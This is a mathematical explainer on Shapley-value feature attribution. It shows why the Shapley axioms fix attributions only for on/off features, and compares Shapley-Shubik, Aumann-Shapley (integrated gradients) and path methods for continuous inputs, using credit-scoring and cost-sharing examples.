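# Why the Shapley axioms do not fix feature attributions for continuous inputs, and what the Aumann-Shapley method adds

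## What is being divided, and why is the Shapley value unique when features are only present or absent?

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. For example, a bank's model might take in an applicant's income, savings and employment history and return a credit score. An attribution method then assigns each of these features a number, called its attribution, which is the part of the score credited to it. Many such methods build on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain or cost among several people that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The rule is well regarded because it is provably the only one that meets four fairly mild conditions when each participant is either in or out.

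Let f be the model, which takes a list of feature values and returns a single number, and let x be the input whose output we want to explain. A score of 700 means little without something to compare it with, so these methods also need a second input, the baseline x'. They divide the difference f(x) − f(x') among the features. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines: all zeros, the population average, a case from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

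The choice of baseline determines what the attributions explain. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) considers an applicant whom a bank has turned down. The applicant could finish high school but can't change their age, so the paper suggests a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age is then the same in both inputs, and all the credit or blame goes to features the applicant can change.

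In this invented example, a lender scores applicants on income, savings and job history. The baseline applicant earns 30,000 a year, has 2,000 in savings, has spent one year in the present job, and scores 400. The real applicant earns 60,000, has 20,000 in savings and ten years in the job, and scores 700. An attribution divides the 300-point difference among the three features.

### The same problem as sharing a cost

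Economists call this task cost sharing. Suppose three towns build a shared water plant. Each town i asks for an amount xᵢ of water a day, and f(x) is the cost of a plant that meets all the demands. The towns must decide how much each should pay. In cost-sharing problems, f never falls when a demand rises, and f(0) = 0 because a plant that serves nobody costs nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi match cost sharing to attribution term by term.

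| Cost sharing | Feature attribution |
|---|---|
| cost function f | model f |
| player | feature |
| the player's demand xᵢ | the feature's value xᵢ in the input |
| zero demand from everybody | baseline x' |
| cost share | attribution |

Attribution differs from cost sharing in two ways. Using more water never lowers the cost, but a credit score may well fall as a feature such as existing debt rises, so an attribution can be negative where a negative cost share would look absurd. Attribution also requires someone to choose the baseline, which is always zero in cost sharing.

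In the simplest kind of cost sharing, a town either joins the plant or stays out, with no choice of amount. A set function v then describes the problem completely by assigning a value v(S) to every group S of players, including the empty group. For the towns, v(S) is the cost of a plant that serves only the towns in S. For the lender, v(S) is the change in the score when the features in S take the applicant's values and the others keep their baseline values. This is one of several ways to get a set function from a model, and Sarpong and Commey describe the choice among them as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. The empty group has value 0, and the full set of players N has value v(N) = f(x) − f(x').

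Suppose the lender's model lifts the score to 700 only when income is high and at least one of the other two features is also good. Then v equals 300 for income with savings, income with job history, and all three together, and 0 for the other five groups, including income alone. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture notes by Narahari (2012), has the same eight numbers in a game where three players divide 300 dollars.

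### The four axioms

Shapley asked what properties a fair division should have and then looked for the rules that have them. His 1953 paper has three axioms. The first is symmetry, which means that renaming the players only renames their shares. The second concerns sums of games. The third concerns carriers. A group D is a carrier if only its members affect the value of any group, so that v(C) = v(C ∩ D) for every group C. Shapley required the members of any carrier to divide exactly v(N) among themselves.

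As Narahari shows, that carrier axiom holds two demands in one. The full set N is always a carrier, so the players between them receive everything there is. And if D is a carrier, then D with any outsider added is still a carrier, which leaves nothing for the outsider. Later authors have mostly split the two apart, and Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, credits Shapley with four axioms, which come to this:

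- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Linearity: if a set function is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of the player's shares in those two.

This version of symmetry follows from Shapley's. If two players are interchangeable, swapping their names leaves v unchanged, so it must also leave the shares unchanged, and the two shares must therefore be equal. For the last axiom, Shapley required only plain sums without weights, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry. This weaker property is usually called additivity, and it is enough for uniqueness.

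Few people dispute efficiency, dummy or symmetry, but linearity is more contested. Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, calls the case for the first three convincing and grants that some may disagree with linearity. Serrano goes further and regards additivity as a mathematical convenience that keeps the solution easy to compute, with less moral weight than the other axioms.

There is still a case for additivity. If the towns receive one bill for construction and another for running costs, it would be odd if their payments depended on whether they divided the bills separately or added them up first. The case is, if anything, stronger for models. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a forest of decision trees, which predicts the average of the individual trees' predictions. One would expect the forest's attributions to be the average of the trees' attributions.

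### The formula, and 300 points divided

We cannot in general give each player the amount they add to the rest of the group, v(N) minus the value of the group without them, because these amounts may not sum to v(N). In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an example where the full group is worth 1 and every smaller group is worth 0. Each of the n players then adds 1 to the rest, so together they would receive n when there is only 1 to divide.

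Shapley's rule avoids the trouble by letting the players arrive one after another. Each player gets the amount by which v rises on his or her arrival. Since that amount depends on who is already there, one takes the average over all n! orders of arrival, each as likely as any other. In a later paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, the share of player i is

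φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the probability that i finds exactly the group S on arrival: the members of S can come before i in |S|! different orders, the remaining n − |S| − 1 players can come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in total.

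In the lender's case, the three features can be moved from their baseline values to the applicant's in six orders. In each order, moving a single feature produces the whole 300-point rise.

| Order | Income | Savings | Job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, job | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| income, job, savings | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| savings, income, job | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| savings, job, income | 300 | 0 | 0 |
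| job, income, savings | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| job, savings, income | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| average | 200 | 50 | 50 |

The formula gives the same result. With three players, its weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. Income adds 0 to the empty group, 300 to savings, 300 to job history and 300 to the pair, so it gets 0 + 50 + 50 + 100 = 200. Savings add 300 to income alone and 0 everywhere else, so they get 50, and job history gets 50 in the same way. Income on its own adds nothing to the score, but it gets two thirds of the credit because in four of the six orders it comes after at least one other feature and adds 300.

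The average over orders can differ greatly from any obvious measure of size. Serrano computes it for a parliament of 100 seats in which a majority needs 51 votes, two parties hold 48 seats each, and four parties hold one seat each. A one-seat party turns a losing group into a winning one only when it arrives fourth and exactly one big party has arrived before it. This happens in a tenth of all orders, so each small party has a tenth of the power with a hundredth of the seats. Each big party has three tenths of the power.

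### Why no other rule meets the axioms

The easier half of the theorem is that the Shapley value satisfies the axioms, which we can check by looking at the orders of arrival. Efficiency holds because the successive rises of v in any one order add up to v(N), so their averages over all orders do too. A dummy adds zero in every order, so its average is zero. Each rise is a difference between two values of v, so it is linear in v, and averaging preserves linearity. For symmetry, we can pair each order with the one in which players i and j have traded places. If the two players are interchangeable, i adds in one order what j adds in its partner, so their averages are equal.

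It is harder to prove that only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. The proof breaks the set function into pieces simple enough that the axioms fully determine the attributions for each one.

Those pieces are the unanimity games. For each non-empty group T, let u_T be the set function that is worth 1 for every group that contains all of T and 0 for every other group. A player outside T never adds anything, so that player gets 0 by the dummy axiom. Any two members of T are interchangeable, so all members get the same share by symmetry. The shares add up to 1 by efficiency. Each member of T therefore gets 1/|T| under any rule that obeys the three axioms.

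Next, every set function with v = 0 for the empty group is a weighted sum of unanimity games, in exactly one way. Suppose the weights are c_T. The sum of all the c_T u_T, evaluated at a group S, picks up the weight of every T that lies inside S and no others. The weights inside S must thus add up to v(S), for each S. One can solve these equations from the bottom up. For a single player, the weight is simply the value of that player alone. For a pair, it is the value of the pair minus the two weights already found, and in general

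c_T = v(T) − (the sum of c_R over all non-empty groups R strictly inside T).

Each step has one equation with one unknown, so the weights exist and are unique. Narahari reaches the same conclusion by counting dimensions, since the 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games are linearly independent and a set function of this kind is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers.

Linearity does the rest. If v is the sum of the c_T u_T, then the share of player i in v is the sum of the shares in the pieces, namely the sum of c_T/|T| over all groups T to which i belongs. Every rule that satisfies the four axioms must give this number. Since the Shapley value is one such rule, it is the only one. (Additivity suffices because one can apply dummy, symmetry and efficiency directly to the scaled game c_T u_T, whose members must then get c_T/|T| each, whether c_T is positive or negative.)

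For the lender, all three single features have weight 0. Income with savings has weight 300, income with job history has weight 300, and savings with job history has weight 0. The weight of the full group is 300 − 300 − 300 = −300. This negative weight corrects for double counting, because savings and job history can substitute for each other and the score rises only once. Income gets half of 300, another half of 300, and a third of −300, which makes 150 + 150 − 100 = 200. Savings get 150 − 100 = 50, and so does job history. This calculation doesn't use orders, but it gives the same values as the averages from the table of orders.

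Shapley proved his theorem for games in which two disjoint groups are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. The argument just given works for any set function. Attribution needs that generality because a model's score for a combination of features may be lower than the sum of its scores for the features separately.

The Shapley value is unique only when all four axioms are required, since dropping any one of them allows other methods. Without efficiency, a method can credit each player with what that player adds when joining all the others. Without dummy, it can split v(N) equally among all players. Without symmetry, it can use a single order of arrival instead of averaging over all orders. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to a product of three features, where the last feature in the order gets all the credit although the three play identical parts.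 Without linearity, a method can split v(N) equally among the players who are not dummies. Income, savings and job history would then get 100 points each, which some applicants might find more natural.

Serrano finds the theorem surprising because none of the axioms, except perhaps dummy, suggests marginal contributions, yet the only rule that satisfies them all is an average of marginal contributions. Readers who distrust additivity can derive the same rule without it. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and dummy with marginality, which requires that a player who adds the same amounts in two games get the same share in both. Serrano reports Young's result that only the Shapley value satisfies marginality, efficiency and symmetry.

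The axioms don't have to hold for every set function to fix the value of a single game v. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that it is enough to impose them on sums and differences of the subgames of v, where a subgame is what remains of v when only some of the players can take part. This largely answers the objection that a bank explaining one score shouldn't need a method that behaves well on every set function. In the lender's case, the subgame of income and savings is 300 times a unanimity game, as is the subgame of income and job history. Subtracting both from v leaves the piece with weight −300, so all the pieces come from v itself.

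Every step of the argument uses only the values of v, so the theorem is about a finite list of numbers, one for each combination of features switched on or off. With n features the list has 2ⁿ entries, including zero for the empty group. That is eight for the lender, 1,024 for a model with ten features, and over a billion for one with thirty. This growth makes exact computation hard.

The Shapley value was already used to explain single predictions when Lundberg and Lee, in 2017, unified several attribution methods in a framework they named SHAP, for Shapley Additive Explanations. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP by citing Shapley's original axioms, and people have continued to cite uniqueness in support of the method.

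Income, however, can take any value between the baseline applicant's 30,000 and the real applicant's 60,000. The lender's model returns a score for someone who earns 45,000, or any other amount in that range, but v has no entry for these scores. What do the four axioms settle when a feature can take such intermediate values?

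## Where does the uniqueness argument fail when a feature can take intermediate values?

The four axioms constrain attributions much less when features can take intermediate values, because one step of the uniqueness proof fails. To find that step, we first need to state the axioms as conditions on the model f itself. In the lender's case, all the combinations of income, savings and job history between the two applicants' values form a three-dimensional box, with the baseline applicant at one corner and the real applicant at the opposite corner.

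Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state the axioms for functions on such a box. In slightly different words, they are:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x').
- Dummy: if changing feature i never changes f, whatever values the other features have, then feature i gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions of αf + βg are α times the attributions of f plus β times the attributions of g.
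- Symmetry: if swapping the values of features i and j never changes f, and the two features have equal input values and equal baseline values, then they get equal attributions.

"Never" here means at no point in the box. Symmetry also applies only to features with equal input values, a condition it didn't need for set functions, where every player is either in or out. No two of the lender's features have the same input value, so symmetry doesn't apply to any pair.

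### What the corners leave out

With a fixed baseline, the set function v contains only the values of f at the 2ⁿ corners of the box, where each of the n features has either its baseline value or its input value. In *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a method that uses only these points a binary features method, and the Shapley value is their main example.

Suppose there are two features, each running from 0 to 1. The unanimity game of the pair is worth 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. The functions x₁x₂, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and min(x₁, x₂) all have these values at the four corners, but at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) they equal 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.5. A unanimity game therefore determines a function only at the corners.

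The Taylor series of f around the baseline is a sum of terms such as x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂, each with its own coefficient. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that, for a group T of two or more features, the weight c_T from Shapley's proof is the sum of all the terms that involve exactly the features in T, evaluated at the input. For example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), x₁x₂ + 3x₁²x₂ and 4x₁x₂ both give the pair a weight of 4, so the powers in f can't be recovered from v.

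Most of the uniqueness proof still works on the box. The proof began by breaking v into unanimity games, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that f breaks up in a similar way. Any f is a sum of pieces, which they call synergy functions, with at most one for each group T. The piece for T depends only on the features in T, and it is zero whenever any of those features is at its baseline value. This decomposition is unique. If f is a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² and the baseline is zero, the pieces are the constant a, bx₁², c sin x₂ and dx₁x₂².

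The dummy axiom still gives nothing to a feature outside T, efficiency fixes the total for each piece, and linearity lets us add up the results, but symmetry no longer always determines how the members of T split a piece. In a unanimity game, the members of T are always interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal shares. But x₁ and x₂ are not interchangeable in dx₁x₂², so the axioms don't determine how to split this piece between them.

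### One function with a free number

The simplest case is f = x₁²x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The function rises from 0 to 1, and we want to know how much of that increase to attribute to x₁. If we call this amount s, then x₂ gets 1 − s by efficiency.

The dummy axiom doesn't apply to f, since f changes with both features. The symmetry axiom doesn't apply because swapping the two values can change the result, as f(0.5, 1) is 0.25 but f(1, 0.5) is 0.5.

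By linearity, the attributions for x₁²x₂ and its mirror image x₁x₂² add up to the attributions for their sum. That sum is symmetric and rises from 0 to 2, so each feature gets 1 from it. Since x₁ gets s from x₁²x₂, it must get 1 − s from x₁x₂², which leaves s for x₂. The share of x₁ in x₁²x₂ therefore equals the share of x₂ in x₁x₂², which is sensible but doesn't determine s. Other symmetric polynomials don't help, because any that contains x₁²x₂ also contains x₁x₂² with the same coefficient.

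Two well-known methods give different values of s. One, which economists call the Shapley-Shubik method, takes the Shapley value of the corner values. If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 first, the output doesn't change until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets the whole 1. In the other order, x₁ gets it. Averaging the two orders gives s = 1/2.

The Aumann-Shapley method, which comes from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, instead moves both features together along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). When both features equal t, a small increase in x₁ raises f at the rate 2t², and a small increase in x₂ raises it at the rate t². The method therefore gives x₁ twice as much credit as x₂ at every point on the line, so s = 2/3.

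Both methods satisfy all four axioms on f. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn verify that integrated gradients, the form of Aumann-Shapley used on neural networks, satisfies efficiency, dummy and linearity. It also satisfies symmetry, because two interchangeable features with equal starting values and equal ending values stay equal all along the straight line, where f is equally steep in both. Any weighted average of the two methods satisfies the axioms too, so s could also be 0.6. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms on continuous inputs.

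The gap between the two methods grows with the powers. All the functions in this table equal 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners.

| Function | Share of x₁, Shapley-Shubik | Share of x₁, Aumann-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁²x₂ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| x₁x₂² | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | 1/2 | 100/101 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the last function to argue against the equal split, which they call "unsophisticated, not to mention intuitively incorrect". They prefer to credit each feature in proportion to the number of times it appears in the product. But the product is zero if either feature is zero, so x₂ is as necessary as x₁, and someone who cares about necessity could defend equal shares. The four axioms are compatible with both views.

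### Functions where the axioms are still enough

For some functions, the axioms fix every share. The simplest are sums in which each term depends on a single feature, such as x₁³ + sin x₂. The dummy axiom assigns the first term's change entirely to x₁ and the second term's to x₂, and linearity lets us add these attributions. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove this using only efficiency, additivity and dummy. Powers make the shares ambiguous only when they appear in products of different features.

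A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above one, such as 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃. When every feature runs from 0 to 1, Shapley's proof works for these functions almost word for word. Each product is symmetric in its features, so those features share it equally and the others get nothing. Linearity then extends the result to sums of products. The problem with x₁²x₂ does not arise here because a multilinear function's corner values determine it completely. A multilinear function of n features has 2ⁿ coefficients, the box has 2ⁿ corners, and each list of corner values fits exactly one such function.

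If the features have different input values, symmetry no longer applies directly, and we need one more axiom. Affine scale invariance requires that changing a feature's unit or zero point leave the attributions as they were. We can then measure every feature that changes on a new scale where its baseline is 0 and its input value is 1. A multilinear function remains multilinear after this change, so the argument applies again. With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 5), for instance, x₁x₂ rises by 15 and each feature gets 7.5. (A feature whose input equals its baseline gets zero. Put its zero point at that value, and every product containing it can be doubled by a change of unit. Its attributions must then equal their own doubles.)

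In Sun and Sundararajan's opening example, a firm buys a part abroad, and its spending is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope of the function at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86. Their formula for a product of three variables attributes about 8.6 of the rise to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86. Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley both give these figures, so the firm can use them to judge its manufacturing and procurement departments without having to defend a choice of method.

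Sun and Sundararajan also prove a converse. If the two methods agree on a smooth function for every choice of baseline and input, then it is a multilinear function plus a sum of single-feature terms. For any other smooth function, the two methods disagree on at least one pair of baseline and input, even though both satisfy the axioms.

We can test whether f belongs to this class by differentiating it twice with respect to one feature and once with respect to another. The result must be zero for every pair of features, but for x₁²x₂ it is 2. Linear regression passes this test, but logistic regression with two or more active features fails because it puts a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. Neural networks use such curves or other nonlinear functions in every layer, so this uniqueness result rarely covers them.

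### Choosing a set function is a separate problem

There is another reason why two people can both compute "the Shapley value" of a model and get different answers. They may have used different set functions. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three ways to get v from a model:

- Fixed baseline: v(S) is the model's output when the features outside S keep their baseline values, as in the lender's case.
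- Random baseline: v(S) is the average of these outputs over many baselines drawn from a distribution, such as the training data.
- Conditional expectation: v(S) is the average output over all cases that share the input's values on the features in S.

In each case, we subtract the empty group's value from every group's value, so that the empty group has value zero. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee proposed it, uses the conditional expectation. If the features are independent, this gives the same attributions as a random baseline drawn from the same distribution. Features in real data are usually correlated, and the conditional expectation can then give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model doesn't use.

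In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the model is f = x₂², which ignores x₁. Nearly half of the cases in the data are (1, 1), nearly half are (1, 2), and a very small fraction are (5, 5). The output at (5, 5) is 25 and the average output is about 2.5, so the attributions must divide a difference of about 22.5. Only the rare case has x₁ = 5, so learning x₁ raises the average from about 2.5 to 25. Learning x₂ has the same effect. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature about 11.25. With a fixed baseline, x₁ would get zero, because changing it never changes f.

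The 11.25 is a reasonable measure of how much an observer learns about the model's output from the value of x₁, but it is misleading as a measure of what the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a fairness review. If a lender complies with a rule against using some feature, a reviewer who relies on conditional expectations may still find a large attribution for that feature and conclude that the lender broke the rule.

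The same problem appears in real data on 442 diabetes patients. The task is to use ten features (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements) to predict how far the disease has progressed a year later. A linear model fitted with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional expectations still gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while a fixed baseline gave all seven zero.

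The results were also sensitive to noise. Adding a tiny amount to the data gives every patient a unique value for each feature, so any single feature identifies the patient, and all ten features get identical attributions.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity, which is the dummy problem again. They add x₁ to the model above, giving x₂² + x₁, and find that x₂ gets 13.25 from the sum, although it gets 22.5 from x₂² and nothing from x₁. The last two figures come from treating each part as a function of one feature. If both features are kept in every calculation, x₂ gets 11.25 from the first part and 2 from the second, which sum to 13.25, as linearity requires. The practical warning about forests of decision trees still applies, because it is natural to explain each tree using only the features that appear in it.

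### How both statements can be true

None of this contradicts Shapley's theorem. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states the theorem for rules that assign shares to every set function on a finite set of players, and the model f doesn't appear in it. In the example with the unused feature, x₁ is a dummy in f but not in v, where it adds 22.5 to the empty group. The attributions violate the dummy axiom on f even though they satisfy every axiom on v.

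A fixed baseline prevents that violation, but it doesn't determine s for x₁²x₂, where the baseline was (0, 0) from the start. There, the result still depends on whether the axioms are required of v or of f. The corner values of x₁²x₂ are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the two players are interchangeable in v, and symmetry on v forces an equal split. Symmetry on f doesn't force one, because the two features are not interchangeable in f.

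The dummy axiom differs in the same way. The function x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂ is zero at all four corners of the box between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both players are dummies in v and must get zero. Inside the box the function is positive and changes with both features, so neither is a dummy in f. By linearity, Aumann-Shapley subtracts each feature's share of x₁²x₂ from its share of x₁x₂, which gives x₁ 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 and x₂ 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. These attributions are informative if one cares about what the function does between the corners, and just odd otherwise.

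The axioms on v are therefore stronger than the axioms on f, since they also apply to features that are useless or interchangeable only at the corners. The extra strength can be stated as a fifth requirement on f, that two models with the same corner values must get the same attributions. When all features run from 0 to 1, this requirement and the four axioms on f leave only Shapley-Shubik, because we can replace any f with the multilinear function that has the same corner values. For other input values, affine scale invariance is needed again. Anyone who applies Shapley's theorem to a continuous model with a fixed baseline has accepted the fifth requirement, usually without mentioning it. The requirement may be sensible, but it has to be justified separately.

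### A uniqueness claim about neural networks

This distinction matters for the claim in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) that the Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies efficiency, dummy, symmetry, linearity and continuity. Continuity here means that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions. The paper states these axioms for the function that a network computes, but its Shapley value uses a fixed baseline and so depends only on that function's values at the corners.

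Ancona and colleagues' uniqueness claim is false for networks, although it follows from Shapley's theorem if their axioms are read as conditions on the set function. They describe it as a direct consequence of Sun and Sundararajan's uniqueness theorem, but that theorem covers only multilinear functions plus single-feature terms. It also relies on affine scale invariance and a condition on the signs of attributions, neither of which is among the five axioms.

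Requiring continuity doesn't make the attribution method unique, although it does exclude integrated gradients on some networks. If f is the larger of x₁ and x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ at the input (1.01, 1) and all of it to x₂ at (1, 1.01). But other methods satisfy all five axioms. For example, we can split each feature's move from baseline to input into two equal steps, treat the steps as separate players, compute their Shapley values, and add each feature's two values. This method uses f at a finite number of points that shift smoothly with the input, so it is continuous whenever f is. It also satisfies the other four axioms. For x₁²x₂, the four half-steps can occur in six orders, and the average share of x₁ over these orders is 7/12, not 1/2.

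The error weakens the reason Ancona and colleagues give for preferring the Shapley value of the corners to the alternatives. It doesn't affect their algorithm, which approximates that value with far fewer model evaluations than exact computation requires.

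## Which methods satisfy the four axioms on continuous inputs?

Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley divide x₁²x₂ differently, but both move from the baseline to the input and credit each change in f to the feature whose movement caused it. Economists call any such method a path method. Each route through the box gives a different path method, and averaging over routes gives further methods. Economists have proved that if attributions must also be non-negative whenever f is non-decreasing in every feature, only path methods and their averages satisfy the axioms.

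### Crediting changes along a path

A path is a curve γ that starts at the baseline x' at time t = 0 and reaches the input x at t = 1. At time t, feature i has the value γᵢ(t) and is changing at the rate γᵢ'(t). Write ∂ᵢf for the slope of f in feature i. The movement of feature i then changes f at the rate ∂ᵢf × γᵢ', and the attribution of feature i adds up these changes over the whole path:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(γ(t)) γᵢ'(t) dt.

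*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) allows a path to be any continuous curve made of smooth pieces, so it can have corners, as it must if it changes one feature at a time. A path is monotone if no feature's value reverses direction along it. From here on, "path" means a monotone path.

For the lender, a path is a series of imaginary applicants that leads from the baseline applicant to the real one. It might raise income all the way to 60,000 before changing savings, or raise all three features a little at a time. Sun and Sundararajan interpret a path as a long chain of what-if questions. We can approximate any path by small steps that each change one feature. A feature's attribution is then the total effect of the steps that change it.

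Three of the axioms follow directly from the integral. By the chain rule, the rates ∂ᵢf × γᵢ' of all the features add up to the rate at which f changes along the curve, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), which is efficiency (and the fundamental theorem for line integrals). A dummy feature has slope zero everywhere, so its integral is zero. Linearity holds because the slope of αf + βg is α times the slope of f plus β times the slope of g.

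Linearity requires using the same path for f, g and αf + βg, so the path may depend on the input and the baseline but not on the model. A method that chose its path to suit each model would still satisfy efficiency and dummy, but generally not linearity.

### Averages, and what symmetry asks of them

A weighted average of path methods satisfies the same three axioms if the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The reasons are the same as for Shapley's average over orders of arrival. The average can also run over infinitely many paths, weighted by a probability distribution. Lundstrom and colleagues call such a method an ensemble of path methods.

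Unlike the other axioms, symmetry can fail for a single path, just as it can for a single order of arrival. Averaging fixes this in both cases. If two features both run from 0 to 1, every path has a mirror image in which the two are swapped, so an average that gives each path the same weight as its mirror image satisfies symmetry.

With two features, symmetry forces this balance, in the sense that replacing every path by its mirror image can't change any attribution. Let f* be f with its two features swapped, and let Δ be the rise in f from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function f + f* is symmetric and rises by 2Δ, so x₁ gets Δ from it. By linearity, the amounts x₁ gets from f and from f* add up to Δ. By efficiency, the amounts x₁ and x₂ get from f* also add up to Δ, so x₁ gets the same amount from f as x₂ gets from f*. On any path, x₂ gets from f* what x₁ gets from f on the mirror image. Replacing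 every path by its mirror image therefore doesn't change what x₁ gets from f.

When two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, the straight line is the only single path that stays the same if the inputs are swapped. The symmetry axiom doesn't apply to inputs with different values, such as (1, 2) with baseline (0, 0), so an asymmetric path is also acceptable there.

### Three ways to reach (2, 1)

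To find out whether there are any other methods, it helps to start with demands that come in whole units. Suppose town A asks for two units of water and town B for one. In this invented example, the plant costs:

| | B gets 0 | B gets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A gets 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A gets 1 | 6 | 11 |
| A gets 2 | 10 | 13 |

The towns have to divide a cost of 13. Along each path, we now add one unit at a time, and the town that receives the unit pays the extra cost. There are three paths from (0, 0) to (2, 1), since B's unit can come last, in the middle or first.

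| Order of units | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 10 | 3 |
| A, B, A | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 |
| B, A, A | 3 + 2 = 5 | 8 |

If we give the three paths weights p, q and r, A's share is 10p + 8q + 5r. With equal weights, A's share is about 7.67 and B's is about 5.33.

*The additivity and dummy axioms in the discrete cost sharing model* (Wang, 1999) proves that, in cost-sharing problems with non-negative shares, an additive method satisfies the dummy axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of paths of this kind. The weights can change with the demands but not with the cost function. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) restates and extends the theorem.

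Moulin and Vohra also show that, for additive methods with non-negative shares, a weaker version of the dummy axiom implies the full one. The weaker version applies only when every agent but one is a dummy, and it requires the remaining agent to pay the whole cost.

Their extension covers additive methods that violate dummy. One such method charges users in proportion to demand, so A would pay two thirds of any bill and B one third, even if A's water cost nothing to supply. Post offices do something similar, though it may sound unfair, when they charge the same for rural and urban mail despite different delivery costs.

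In the extended theorem, paths can take larger jumps, and the cost of a jump can go to any one agent, including one whose demand didn't change. For demands (2, 1), there are eight chains of jumps from (0, 0) to (2, 1) that never reduce a demand. Moulin and Vohra require the costs of successive jumps to go to different agents. With two agents, the costs must therefore alternate between them, so each chain gives two methods, depending on which agent is charged first. Every additive method is an average of these sixteen methods, and the dummy axiom removes thirteen of the sixteen.

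### Why there are no others

We can see why by treating the demands as points on a grid. For demands (2, 1), the grid has six points joined by seven arrows, four for A and three for B. Each arrow adds one unit to that town's demand, and its cost is the amount that unit adds to the bill. In the example, A's arrows cost 6, 4, 3 and 2, and B's cost 8, 5 and 3.

Additivity and non-negative shares imply that each town's share is a weighted sum of the costs at the grid points, with the same weights for every cost function. To prove this, Moulin and Vohra write the cost function as a weighted sum of functions whose values are all 0 or 1. For example, the plant's costs are 6 times the function that is 1 wherever the cost is at least 6, plus 2 times the function that is 1 wherever the cost is at least 8, and so on up to 13.

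Under the dummy axiom, A pays nothing towards a cost that depends only on B's demand. If two cost functions have the same costs on all of A's arrows, their difference depends only on B's demand, so A must pay the same in both. A's share is therefore a weighted sum of the costs of A's own arrows, and the same holds for B.

None of these weights can be negative. For example, suppose a plant costs 1 if A gets two units or B gets one, and 0 otherwise. The only one of A's arrows that adds to the cost is the one for A's second unit when B has no water. A's share therefore equals that arrow's weight, and shares can't be negative. A similar cost function exists for every other arrow.

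Efficiency then requires the two towns' shares to add up to the cost at (2, 1), whatever the plant would cost at (1, 0). Raising the cost at (1, 0) by one adds one to the cost of the arrow into that point and subtracts one from the cost of each of the two arrows out of it. The total stays the same only if the weight of the arrow in equals the combined weight of the arrows out. The same holds at every point between the start and the end, and the weights of the arrows into (2, 1) must add up to 1.

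These are the rules for one unit of liquid that flows from (0, 0) to (2, 1) without leaking. Any such flow is a mixture of paths. To find them, we can follow arrows with positive flow from start to finish, subtract the smallest flow on any of these arrows from all of them, and repeat until no flow is left. The amount subtracted each time is the weight of that path.

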